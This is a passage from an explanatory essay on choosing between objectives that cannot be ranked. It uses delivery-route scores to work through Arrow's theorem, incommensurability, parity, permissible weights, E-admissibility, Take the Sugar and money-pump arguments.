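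Vamplew and colleagues' strongest argument is practical, and it holds even if a suitable single reward exists. A vehicle that learns only from the total at w = 0.7 learns that A is worth 6.6, but not how much of this comes from speed. If the engineers lower w to 0.4, it has to learn again. A vehicle with a separate estimate for each objective can recalculate at once, and engineers can see which trade-off led to a bad decision. Vamplew and colleagues also think several objectives would make a very capable agent safer than one that pursues a single simple reward without limit. This argument is weaker, because an agent that maximises a weighted sum still maximises one number. Its safety depends on which terms the designers include and how they combine them.

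### Arrow's theorem with objectives as voters

So far each objective has come with scores. Suppose instead that each one only ranks the options, and that nobody can say whether a preference on one objective is stronger than a preference on another. The position is then much like an election, with objectives in the place of voters, and the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 applies. It concerns rules that turn a finite number of rankings of at least three options into an overall ranking, under three conditions:

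- Whatever the individual rankings are, the overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- If every objective ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each objective orders those two, not on any other option.

Arrow proved that every such rule follows one objective. If X ranks strictly above Y on that objective, it also ranks strictly above Y overall, regardless of the other objectives. The others can affect the ranking only when X and Y tie on that objective, as in a lexicographic ordering, which satisfies all three conditions.

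Majority rule shows what goes wrong. Take three new routes and add comfort as a third objective:

| Route | Speed | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Q | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Route P beats Q on speed and comfort, Q beats R on speed and safety, and R beats P on safety and comfort. Each route loses to another by two objectives to one. If the vehicle compares two routes and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on the order of comparison. Starting with P and Q leads to R, starting with Q and R leads to P, and starting with P and R leads to Q.

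The scores contain information that the rankings leave out. Q is only one point slower than P but eight points safer. Adding the scores with equal weights gives Q 18, R 17 and P 15, so the cycle disappears. This works only if a point of speed is comparable with a point of safety or comfort. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds for scores without a common unit. Changing the zero point and unit of the speed scale can turn P and Q's speeds of 9 and 8 into 9 and 1, or any other two numbers in the same order. A rule that must ignore such changes, and must compare P and Q without considering other routes, can use the speed scores only to tell which route is faster. Swing weighting elicits the missing exchange rate between the scales.

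Engineers can rank routes by their lowest score without knowing how much a point is worth, as long as a given score, such as 2, is equally bad on every objective. By this rule, R wins with 2, and P and Q tie at 1. Engineers can also give up one of Arrow's conditions. The Pareto method doesn't satisfy completeness, and it keeps all three routes. Awarding points for first, second and third place doesn't satisfy the last condition, so adding a route can reverse the order of two others, as the long detour did when the engineers rescaled scores.

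The first condition, that the rule must handle every possible set of rankings, is also more demanding for objectives than it may seem. Voters can have almost any preferences, but engineers with one fixed list of routes don't need such a rule, because they can look at the three routes and decide. The theorem matters more for a vehicle that has to apply one rule in towns its engineers have never seen.

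Preferences between lotteries also give information about the strength of preferences. Pitis presents a theorem about combining such preferences by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each objective's preferences and the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, using the same probabilities, and the combined preferences rank two lotteries equally whenever every objective's preferences do, a condition known as Pareto indifference. Then the combined utility is a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities, plus a constant.

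If speed and safety scores are the two objectives' utilities, any nonlinear rule breaks one of these conditions. Taking the lower of the two average scores breaks independence. This rule ranks A and C equally, so independence requires a coin toss between A and C to rank equally with a coin toss between C and C, which is the same as C. But the rule ranks the toss between A and C higher. Taking the lower score of each trip and then averaging satisfies independence but breaks Pareto indifference. A guaranteed (5, 5) and a coin toss between A and C are equally good for speed and equally good for safety, yet this rule scores the first 5 and the second 1. A customer who needs a trip that is both reasonably fast and reasonably safe would prefer the guaranteed (5, 5), and has good reason to reject Pareto indifference.

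Someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's conditions still has to choose the weights. The conditions don't even require positive weights, and w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 both satisfy them, although one sends the vehicle along C and the other along A.

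## Arguments that some options cannot be ranked

It is hard to say whether w should be 0.4 or 0.6, but that alone doesn't show that A and C can't be ranked, because there might be a correct weight that nobody has found. Many philosophers nevertheless think that some pairs of options violate completeness, since neither is better and they aren't equally good. These philosophers disagree about how such options are related.

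### Values without a common unit

Two values are incommensurable when no unit measures both. The idea goes back to Greek mathematicians, who did not recognise irrational numbers and so had no common unit for the side and the diagonal of a square, though they could still see that the diagonal was longer.

Values that can't be measured in the same unit can still be compared. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, uses the example of justice and mercy. Justice may be better than mercy for keeping a state secure and legitimate, and mercy may be better than justice for being godly. Particular acts can also be compared. A state policy of proportional punishment does more for the state's legitimacy than a parking attendant's merciful decision not to write one ticket. Incommensurable values therefore don't imply that options can't be ranked, although two options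 that can't be compared at all also can't be measured in the same unit.

A comparison has to be made in some respect. Chalk is neither better nor worse than cheese in general, but cheese tastes better. If the respect doesn't apply to one of the items, as when someone asks whether the number four is tastier than an egg, the question makes no sense, and Chang doesn't count it as a case of incomparability. The delivery routes are compared by how good each is overall, given both speed and safety.

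### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz imagines someone who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. The argument that they aren't equally good either has four premises:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 in pay is better than the legal career without it.
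3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the musical one.
4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one is better than the other.

If the two careers were equally good, premises 2 and 4 would imply that the better-paid legal career is better than the musical one, which contradicts premise 3. So the two careers aren't equally good. By premise 1, neither is better, so they are unranked.

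The argument also applies to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French Forces in England and staying at home to help his mother live. If the two options were exactly equal, a slightly safer journey to England would settle the choice, but it seems unlikely to do so.

Premise 4 is the least controversial. If two bags weigh the same, any bag heavier than one of them is also heavier than the other. *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (Broome 1997) treats the general principle as part of logic.

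Premise 2 holds only if the supposed improvement makes the option better. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) considers the objection that more pay makes the job a better legal career but not a better career. She replies that the argument also works for two legal careers, one in corporate law and one in public interest law. More of a good thing can also make the whole worse, as when too much pleasure unbalances a life. But the argument requires only one change that makes an option better, and someone with two otherwise identical job offers surely has reason to take the one that pays more.

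The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes another reply, that values sort options into "clumps". On a simple version, all careers in a clump are equally good, so a raise that leaves the legal career in its clump doesn't improve it. Premise 2 would then be false, but the better-paid of the two otherwise identical jobs would also be no better.

That leaves premises 1 and 3, each a claim that one career is not better than the other. Someone who can't tell which is better might accept either claim by mistake.

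### Ignorance of the ranking

Epistemicists think that for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal, even if we can't find out which. Donald Regan defends this view for any two items described in enough detail.

Their best argument is that ignorance would produce the same judgments. Suppose the legal career is in fact better for someone by the equivalent of $20,000, but that person can judge the difference only to within $50,000. The person can't tell which career is better, and still can't after $1,000 is added. They might well accept premises 1 and 3, although both are false.

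This explanation works less well when the chooser's own judgment settles which option is better. In an example from *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017), you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and find that neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If the cream makes too little difference to notice, you can add more. Your judgment normally settles what tastes better to you, so there seems to be no hidden ranking to discover.

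The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the first taste fades from memory before you try the second, as had happened to him with whiskies. Chang answered that one could compare two dresses side by side instead. This is a good answer, but the argument covers only matters of personal liking. An epistemicist could accept the argument and still hold that careers and public policies always have a ranking.

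In Chang's example, members of a university hiring committee study the work of two philosophers in great detail and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks they have positive evidence for this conclusion, and that an epistemicist has to explain why careful people so often get such cases wrong. But the evidence may show only that neither philosopher is much more talented. There could still be a small difference that the committee can't detect.

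She also offers a version that doesn't depend on judgments about particular cases. Suppose a legal career pays so little that it is worse than the musical one, and its salary then rises until it is better. Chang finds it plausible that no single dollar could take it from worse to better. If so, at some salary it is neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then 50 cents less would make the legal career worse and 50 cents more would make it better, a difference of only a dollar.

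An epistemicist will say that a dollar can make this difference, because with any fixed weight a small change can alter which option ranks higher. At w = 0.5, for example, A overtakes C when A's speed passes 9. The abstract version of the argument therefore won't persuade anyone who already believes in a precise weight.

The main difficulty for epistemicists is saying what people are ignorant of when they can't rank two options. Sartre's student doesn't know how the war will go, but suppose he knew everything that would happen on either path and still couldn't rank them. An epistemicist would have to say that there is a correct exchange rate between his duties to his mother and to his country, and that something makes it correct even though he could never discover it. This isn't impossible, but it is a lot to accept to save completeness.

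### Incomparability

Raz concludes that the two careers can't be compared, and he calls such options incommensurable. He also has an argument that doesn't rely on small improvements. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this is partly because being a companion involves believing that companionship and money can't be compared. He doesn't think companionship is worth more than money, because if it were, anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason. He thinks such people have just chosen a different kind of life.

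Elizabeth Anderson argues that some comparisons serve no purpose and therefore have no true answer. If you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, you would ask what you owed each person, without working out how much each was worth.

These arguments explain why people refuse to make some comparisons, and why we might think less of someone who made them, but they don't show that the comparisons have no answer. Chang objects that Raz's account makes comparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. She also replies to Anderson that we sometimes need to make such comparisons.

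Extreme cases are a more general problem for incomparability. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, so the difference between music and sculpture does not by itself prevent comparison. That difference alone therefore cannot explain why it is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Someone who believes in incomparability has to explain why it begins only when the sculptor is good enough.

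### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity even though neither was more creative and they weren't equally creative. She calls this fourth relation parity. To show that it makes sense, she imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". Given two identical bowls of ice cream, this person would say they can't be compared for taste because neither tastes better, overlooking the possibility that they are equally good. Chang thinks people who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equally good" may have overlooked parity in the same way.

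Her chaining argument tries to show that some unranked options are comparable:

1. Mozart and Michelangelo are unranked for creativity.
2. A series of imaginary sculptors connects Michelangelo to a very bad sculptor, whom Chang names Talentlessi. Each differs slightly from the next in one respect that matters to creativity.
3. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative.
4. A small difference in one respect can't make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before.
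5. Applying premise 4 at each step of the series shows that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

Since none of the usual three relations holds between them, there must be a fourth.

Chang accepts that premise 4 has exceptions. Suppose we can't weigh one person's well-being against another's, so we rank situations only by Pareto dominance. Then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable. But raising the first person's well-being in the second situation from 9 to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so one small change makes the two situations comparable. She therefore limits the premise to cases in which we can balance the different respects against each other.

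Critics question premise 4 even in those cases. Andersson's *Parity and comparability* raises the worry that it begs the question. Someone who believes that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable already thinks that comparability ends somewhere in the series. Premise 4 rules this out, so it can't be used to persuade them.

The chaining argument also resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether the chaining argument makes the same mistake. Chang answers that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, 0 is a natural number and adding 1 to a natural number always gives another, so 1, 2, 3 and so on are natural numbers too. She also suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, since two things either are comparable or aren't, but she admits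 that this may not be decisive. Her main reply is that hard cases differ from vague ones.

### Vagueness and the collapsing argument

John Broome thinks hard cases are vague. When a man is borderline bald, it is neither true nor false that he is bald. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that one career is better than another. Premises 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument are true only if claims like this are false, so if Broome is right, those premises are not true.

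Broome compares an adventurous career with a series of secure careers that differ only in pay. The secure career is better at the highest salaries and the adventurous one is better at the lowest, but neither seems better across a range of salaries in between. His account of what is true within this range depends on the collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y.

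1. Suppose that within the range it is simply false that either career is better, but that the upper edge of the range is vague.
2. At a salary on this edge, it is false that the adventurous career is better, and neither true nor false that the secure one is.
3. By the collapsing principle, the secure career is better. The salary is therefore above the range and not on a vague edge.
4. The same reasoning applies to the lower edge. So if it is false throughout the range that either career is better, both edges must be perfectly sharp.

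Broome finds it incredible that the range has sharp edges nobody could detect. He concludes that within the range it is neither true nor false that the secure career is better. His own view still has a sharp boundary between salaries at which it is true that the secure career is better and those at which it isn't true. He admits this is hard to believe and calls it the lesser of two evils.

Broome supports the principle with an example about Canberra, where suburbs are named after great Australians. Suppose it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye. If you had to name the next suburb after the greater of the two, you should clearly choose Exe. He infers that Exe must have been greater.

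The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose Exe and Wye have identical achievements, except that Exe also did something that is a borderline case of an achievement. Wye was certainly not greater. Whether Exe was greater depends on whether the extra deed counts, so it is neither true nor false that Exe was greater. But the collapsing principle implies that Exe was greater, and therefore that the deed counts, which contradicts the assumption that it is a borderline case. Choosing Exe is sensible because Exe can't be the lesser candidate, but that doesn't prove Exe is greater.

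Chang instead objects that the principle is plausible only for qualities that numbers can measure, such as weight, where the slightest tilt of a scale shows which object is heavier. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker principle meant to avoid the usual counterexamples.

But the vagueness view doesn't need the collapsing principle. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues without it that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of hard cases. Everyone accepts that many words are vague, and "better" is surely one of them. If vagueness explains why a small raise doesn't settle the choice of career, we have less reason to believe in a fourth relation. In a later reply to critics, Chang agrees that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness.

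Chang's main objection is that we may settle a borderline case arbitrarily, but not a hard comparison between options. Suppose Jack and Jill must each put Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, in a pile marked "bald" or a pile marked "not bald". They know everything about his hair, and nothing depends on the result. Jack could toss a coin, and if Jill put Herbert in the other pile, they would have no real disagreement. Now suppose they must say whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than breaking it to make many people happy. Chang thinks that a coin toss can't settle this, and that if Jack and Jill gave different answers, they would have a real disagreement, with arguments on both sides.

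The examples do differ, but the difference may come from their subject matter rather than the structure of the comparison. We use "bald" to describe people and "morally better" to decide what to do, so it isn't surprising that we argue more about the second. Broome says vagueness can be important. Chang replies that existing theories of vagueness allow borderline cases to be settled arbitrarily, so anyone who thinks some cases can't be settled that way needs a new theory. This reply challenges the vagueness view but doesn't refute it.

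### A range of permissible weights

In the last account, *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022) represent a comparison by the set of all preference orderings that people may permissibly hold. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. If some permissible orderings rank route A above route C and others rank C above A, neither route is better and they aren't equally good.

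In the delivery example, suppose the permissible weights on speed are those from 0.4 to 0.6. The table shows the scores at three of these weights. A+ is a slightly faster version of A, with scores of (9.5, 1).

| Route | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| A+ | 4.4 | 5.25 | 6.1 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

A is better than C at a weight of 0.6 and worse at 0.4, so the two are unranked. A+ is better than A at every permissible weight, but it is still better than C at 0.6 and worse at 0.4, so A+ and C are unranked too. All four premises of the small-improvement argument are therefore true in the model, which shows that they are consistent. Being unranked isn't transitive, since A+ and A are both unranked with C although A+ is better than A. "Better than" remains transitive because it is transitive within every ordering.

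B is Pareto-optimal, but it ranks below both A and C because it is worse than each of them at every permissible weight. A larger improvement to A can also make it rank above C. With safety fixed at 1, A is better than C at every permissible weight if A's speed exceeds 13, and worse at every permissible weight if A's speed is below about 6.3. Between those speeds, the two are unranked.

If "unranked" means "incomparable", the chaining argument fails in this model, because a tiny increase in speed alone, past 6.3, takes A from worse than C to unranked with C. The model can equally be read as a model of parity. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's definition, two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either. The scores and permissible weights are the same on both readings.

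Rabinowicz's full account has 15 possible relations between two options. You can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent or have no preference. Each of these four attitudes may or may not be permissible, but at least one must be, which leaves 15 combinations. To keep incomparability separate from parity, one could call two options incomparable when the only permissible attitude is to have no preference.

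The model also allows unranked options to differ in how close they are to being ranked. Hájek and Rabinowicz call one option "almost better" than another if close to 100% of the permissible orderings rank it higher. If equal-length intervals of w count equally, A ranks above C at half the permissible weights, and A+ ranks above C at about 58% of them. A version of A with a speed of 12.5 would rank above C at about 95%, so it might count as almost better.

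These shares depend on how one measures the range. The weights from 0.4 to 0.6 correspond to exchange rates from 0.67 to 1.5 points of safety for a point of speed. If one measures the range by exchange rate instead of by weight, A ranks above C in 60% of it instead of 50%. The choice of measure affects any claim about how close A and C are, but not the claim that they are unranked.

"Almost better" can also produce cycles. Take 100 options in a fixed order, and suppose the permissible orderings are the 100 you get by repeatedly moving the top option to the bottom. Each option ranks above the next in 99 of the orderings, and the last also ranks above the first in 99.

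Hájek and Rabinowicz use this to answer an argument in population ethics that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The argument links the two through a series of populations, each supposedly better than the one before. They reply that some steps lead only to a population that is almost better, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, consider the proposal a step forward but argue that it can avoid the conclusion only by accepting serious drawbacks.

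Vagueness can be modelled in a very similar way. On a common theory, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise. Broome applies this theory to an argument by the economist Amartya Sen, who ranks social arrangements using a range of possible weights on different people's interests. Each set of weights is one way of making "better" precise. The table for the routes is the same as before. At every weight, A is better, C is better or they are equal, so it is true that one of these relations holds, although none of them is true on its own. The statement that A and C satisfy completeness is therefore true, whereas it is false if the weights are instead permissible, as in Hájek and Rabinowicz's model.

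An epistemicist could also use the table, by treating 0.4 to 0.6 as the weights that people can't yet rule out. The three accounts differ in what they imply about someone who firmly prefers A to C. An epistemicist thinks this person may be mistaken. On the vagueness view, the belief that A is better than C is neither true nor false. Hájek and Rabinowicz think the preference is permissible, so the person isn't making a mistake.

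### What a range of weights might leave out

Chang's objection to vagueness also applies to permissible weights. She grants that Mozart may come out as more creative on one weighting and less creative on another. But she thinks that even when we know all the admissible weightings, we can still ask which of them, if any, we ought to adopt. People who disagree about whether originality matters more than clarity in philosophy are having a real argument, not just exercising different permissions.

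A defender of the model could answer that such arguments are about which weights are permissible. If you convince me that originality matters more, you have narrowed the range of permissible weights. This reply explains many disagreements, but not the kind Chang has in mind, in which people agree on the range and still argue about the choice. It is hard to test whether any such disagreements remain, because people rarely agree on the range first.

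Another objection is to using numbers at all. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that options can't be on a par if each one's value is an interval. The routes show one way in which intervals lose information. A+ is faster than A and just as safe, but their scores overlap. Over the permissible weights, A scores between 4.2 and 5.8 and A+ between 4.4 and 6.1. Someone who saw only these intervals might conclude that the routes are unranked. A model with permissible weights avoids this mistake because it compares the two routes at the same weight each time, so the objection to intervals doesn't automatically apply to it.

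The limits of the range are also suspiciously sharp, since it is hard to see why a weight of 0.4 should be permissible and 0.399 not. The best response is probably to let the limits be vague, so that some weights are clearly permissible, some clearly not, and others borderline. If 0.45 and 0.55 were clearly permissible, A and C would be unranked however one settled the borderline weights. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) disputes Broome's claim that vagueness leaves no room for unranked options, and shows how to add vagueness to a model that contains them.

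### Evidence from people's choices

Whether people have complete preferences is a separate question from whether values rank all options completely. Someone might have no preference between two careers even if one is better, or might firmly prefer one even if neither is better.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested using small improvements to tell preference from indifference. Chang cites work by Messerli and Reuter as evidence that people do make the judgments in the small-improvement argument. Such judgments show that the premises appeal to people other than philosophers, but not that the premises are true, since people who were unsure of the ranking might answer the same way.

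Psychologists have also studied which trade-offs people find difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas (2001) that used three kinds of option:

- commodities, which people properly buy and sell
- currencies, which stand in for commodities
- noncommodities, which people can't transfer, such as pain, or which lose value when traded, such as friendship

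Participants tended to choose noncommodities over commodities and currencies, and they found choices between noncommodities and currencies easiest. Beattie and Barlas think people make these choices by following a rule rather than calculating a trade-off.

This fits Raz's claim that people don't treat friendship as something with a price. But it isn't good evidence that they leave friendship and money unranked, because choices between unranked options should be hard, and participants found these the easiest. Someone who always puts friendship before money ranks friendship strictly first, a ranking Raz rejects. Participants may also have followed the rule because a good friend is supposed to, in which case larger sums might have changed their answers.

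A direct test for incomplete preferences needs more than forced choices, since a person with no preference will still pick something. Researchers could let participants leave the choice to a coin toss, and then improve one option slightly. In the delivery example, a manager might toss a coin between A and C, toss again between A+ and C, and always take A+ over A. Indifference can't explain this pattern, because a manager who was indifferent between A and C and preferred A+ to A should also prefer A+ to C.

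Unranked options could explain the pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The manager might have a ranking but be too unsure of it to rely on it. They might want to avoid responsibility for a bad result, or not think the choice is worth the effort. They might also value the mixture itself, for example because they judge each choice by the lower of its two expected scores. In that case the manager has complete preferences and would toss a coin because they prefer that to either route.

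Researchers can test some of these explanations by charging a small fee for the coin toss. Someone who values the mixture has a reason to pay, but someone who merely has no preference has little reason to. Researchers can also give participants more information and time. If participants then stop choosing the coin toss, ignorance was probably part of the explanation. If they keep choosing it, they may have no preference to discover, but this wouldn't show whether A and C are incomparable, on a par or a vague case, because all three accounts allow the same choices.

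## Choosing when preferences are incomplete

A manager who can't rank A and C still has to send the vehicle down one road. The economist Amartya Sen (1997) calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. The optimal and maximal options are the same when preferences are complete and transitive, but when preferences are incomplete, there may be several maximal options and no optimal one.

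Sen uses the example of Buridan's ass. If the ass can't rank the two bales of hay, neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. But both are maximal, because no option is better than either, and both are better than starving. The ass can therefore reasonably choose either bale, but it will starve if it waits for an optimal option. Lamport worried instead that a physical device might take too long to decide.

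A finite list of options always contains a maximal option, meaning one that no other option beats, provided that strict preferences don't form a cycle. An agent can start with any option and keep moving to a better one. Without cycles it never returns to an option it has left, so because the list is finite, it must eventually reach a maximal one.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

Suppose the permissible weights on speed run from 0.3 to 0.7, a wider range than in the last section.

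| Route | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 5 | 6.6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 |

B is now maximal. Neither A nor C is better than B, because B scores higher than A at 0.3 and higher than C at 0.7. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter standard, E-admissibility, which allows an option only if it is best, or tied for best, on at least one permissible weighting. A and C pass this test, but B fails because it doesn't come first at any weight. (Levi's standard also covers ranges of probabilities.) Every E-admissible option is maximal, since an option that is best or tied for best at some weight can't lose to the same rival at every weight.

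One argument for Levi's standard is that a manager who chooses B can't defend that choice consistently. The manager would have to put little value on speed when rejecting A and a high value on it when rejecting C.

Oddly, though, E-admissibility allows B when the choice is between A and B or between B and C, but forbids it when all three are available, even though neither A nor C is better than B. A cautious manager also has a reason to like B, which scores 4 at every weight, while A and C each fall to 3.4 at one end of the range.

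The disagreement disappears if the vehicle may randomise and only average scores matter. A fair coin toss between A and C then dominates B, so B is no longer maximal. The same holds for any finite list of options if the range of weights includes its endpoints. A standard minimax argument shows that if an option is not best at any permissible weight, some mixture of the others scores higher at every permissible weight.

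### Take the Sugar

In *Take the Sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare asks what to do when you don't know which of two unranked options you would be choosing. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't change that. Someone flips a fair coin to decide which item goes into which of two closed boxes, then puts a dollar in the left one. Do you have to take the left box?

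Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, gives a version with more at stake. A donor must deliver cash to one of two charities that are on a par, a meals programme for homeless people and an arts programme at a school in a poor area. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A man with a heavy suitcase is walking east, and the donor could give him a lift. Two plausible principles conflict here:

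- **Unanimity:** if one option has the higher expected value on every permissible way of valuing the outcomes, you ought to take it.
- **Link:** if you are certain that neither option will turn out better than the other, you aren't required to take either.

The delivery routes give an example of the conflict. Let the permissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, as in the last section, and suppose the vehicle must choose between two unmarked roads. One is A and the other is C, and each is equally likely to be the east road. The east road also has a shortcut that adds 0.5 to speed. If the east road is A, the vehicle gets (9.5, 1) by going east and (1, 9) by going west. If the east road is C, it gets (1.5, 9) by going east and (9, 1) by going west. In both cases the two outcomes are unranked, so Link allows the vehicle to go west. But the expected score is 5 at every permissible weight for going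 west and between 5.2 and 5.3 for going east. Unanimity therefore requires the vehicle to go east, as do maximality and E-admissibility.

Hare's "Take the Sugar" argues that you should take the left box. Both boxes offer the same chances of getting the egg or the album, but only the left one also contains a dollar. That gives you a reason to take the left box, and you have no corresponding reason to take the right one.

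Schoenfield accepts Link and rejects Unanimity, so she thinks the donor may go either way. She argues that expected value is only a guide to getting good outcomes when we don't know what will happen. If the donor knows that going east won't lead to a better outcome than going west, requiring the donor to go east would make sense only if expected value mattered for its own sake. She compares this requirement to a doctor's insistence on spinach over kale when neither would make the patient healthier than the other.

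Bales, Cohen and Handfield reach a similar conclusion in *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2014). They defend a principle they call Competitiveness. Roughly, you may take an option if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than those of the alternatives. The right-hand box passes this test, so they reject Hare's theory.

Repeating the choice strengthens the case for Hare's view. Over 100 independent trips, always going east gives a better total at every permissible weight about 87% of the time, because the A trips and C trips roughly cancel out and the shortcuts add up. Link doesn't apply to the whole series, since nobody is certain in advance that neither total will be better. Someone who expects many such choices therefore has a good reason to take the sugar each time, but the conflict remains for a single choice.

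The answer also depends on why the options are unranked. On the epistemicist and vagueness views, the donor can't be certain that neither charity is better, so Link doesn't apply and the lift can settle the matter.

### Swaps that end in a loss

Incomplete preferences cause a different problem when choices come in sequence. Suppose the manager has booked A+, the version of A that scores (9.5, 1), and someone offers C in exchange. A+ and C are unranked, so the manager may accept. If someone then offers A in exchange for C, the manager may accept again and end up with A, which is as safe as A+ but half a point slower. This couldn't happen to a manager with complete and transitive preferences who never accepted a worse option, because A would then have to be at least as good as A+.

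Ruth Chang suggested a case of this kind in 1997, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses one in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) to argue that rational preferences are complete. A money pump is a series of offers that leaves someone worse off by their own standards, even though they knew every offer in advance. For the routes, the argument runs as follows:

1. The manager can keep A+ or give it up for a later choice between C and A. Giving it up is permissible, because it can lead to C, which is no worse than A+.
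2. At the later choice, taking A is permissible, because A is no worse than C.
3. So two permissible choices lead to A, although the manager could have kept A+.
4. Rational preferences don't permit a foreseeable loss of this kind.

A person with cyclic preferences accepts each swap in a money pump because they strictly prefer the new option. The manager's preferences don't require any of the swaps, and keeping C at the second step would avoid the loss. Gustafsson therefore needs the strong premise 4, on which preferences are irrational if they merely allow a loss. Premise 2 also assumes that the manager may ignore A+ once it is gone. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity depend on this argument because they all assume completeness.

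The philosopher Elliott Thornley answers with a rule against choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. After giving up A+, the manager must refuse A and keep C. This violates no preference, since C is no worse than A.

The rule never requires an agent to act against a preference if strict preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee both the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now faces Y and Z. The rule could require acting against a preference only if it ruled out Y and left Z, and Z was worse than Y. But then Y would be worse than X, and so, by transitivity, would Z. The agent would have turned down X for two worse options, which an agent with foresight wouldn't do.

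The rule can be impossible to follow if the manager can't foresee which routes will close. If the manager gives up A+ for C and roadworks unexpectedly close C, the only routes left may be A and an even slower version of A. Both are worse than A+, so the rule forbids both. The manager ends up with a worse route than A+, but bad luck explains that loss at least as well as incomplete preferences do.

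Gustafsson can object that an option the manager no longer has shouldn't affect what to do now. Under the rule, two managers with the same preferences and the same remaining options might have to choose differently because one of them once had A+. This is less strange than it sounds because the rule doesn't make C better than A for either manager. It only helps one of them choose between two permissible options in a way that avoids a loss.

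### Acting as if preferences were complete

Another reply accepts the rule but denies that the preferences stay incomplete in any way that matters, because an agent that avoids every foreseeable loss comes to behave as if it had complete preferences. Suppose a fleet manager, with permissible weights from 0.4 to 0.6, foresees two offers:

- give up 10 points of speed for 8 points of safety
- give up 10 points of safety for 8 points of speed

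Each offer is an improvement under some permissible weights and a loss under others, so the manager may accept either one. Accepting both would lose 2 points of speed and 2 points of safety, so a manager who has accepted the first must refuse the second. These choices match those of someone whose weight on speed is at most 0.44. Further offers can again narrow the range of weights that fit the manager's choices.

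If the manager plans a whole year at once and may randomise, the earlier minimax argument applies to the plans, so any maximal plan is best at some single permissible weight. An observer who saw only the year's decisions couldn't tell this manager from one who had held that weight all along.

This is a good argument that incomplete preferences don't excuse inconsistent exchange rates. It doesn't show that the manager has discovered a correct weight or formed a new preference. A second manager with the same preferences could accept the other offer, and so choose as if the weight were at least 0.56. The incompleteness would then show up as different choices by different managers, or in different years. The reply is more worrying for anyone who wants an agent's lack of preference to keep controlling its behaviour after many decisions.

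### Picking and committing

Neither maximality nor Thornley's rule determines whether the manager should start with A or C. The manager could pick one, perhaps by tossing a coin. If the two are unranked, neither pick is worse than the other.

Chang thinks that when someone's reasons leave two careers on a par, they can do more than pick one. They can commit to it, and the commitment itself creates a new reason in its favour. On her view, Raz's would-be clarinettist can make a musical career the better one for them by committing to it. Someone who becomes a lawyer just because it was the easiest path hasn't committed to anything, and Chang calls this drifting.

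Picking and committing may look the same on the day of the choice, but the difference should show later. Someone who picked music by tossing a coin has no new reason to refuse an equally good legal job a month later, while someone who committed to music does. Commitment also gives a reason to refuse more options than Thornley's rule forbids. After swapping A+ for C, a manager who follows the rule must refuse A but may go back to A+. A manager who has committed to C has a reason to refuse both.

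Chang holds that commitments can create reasons only when the other reasons leave the choice open, so people can't make a terrible option good by committing to it. It is harder to explain why someone should commit to music rather than law in the first place. In these cases the existing reasons don't favour either option, so the commitment looks as arbitrary as a coin toss. Chang can reply that the commitment isn't meant to respond to a reason, and that the person stands behind it in a way that nobody stands behind the result of a coin toss.

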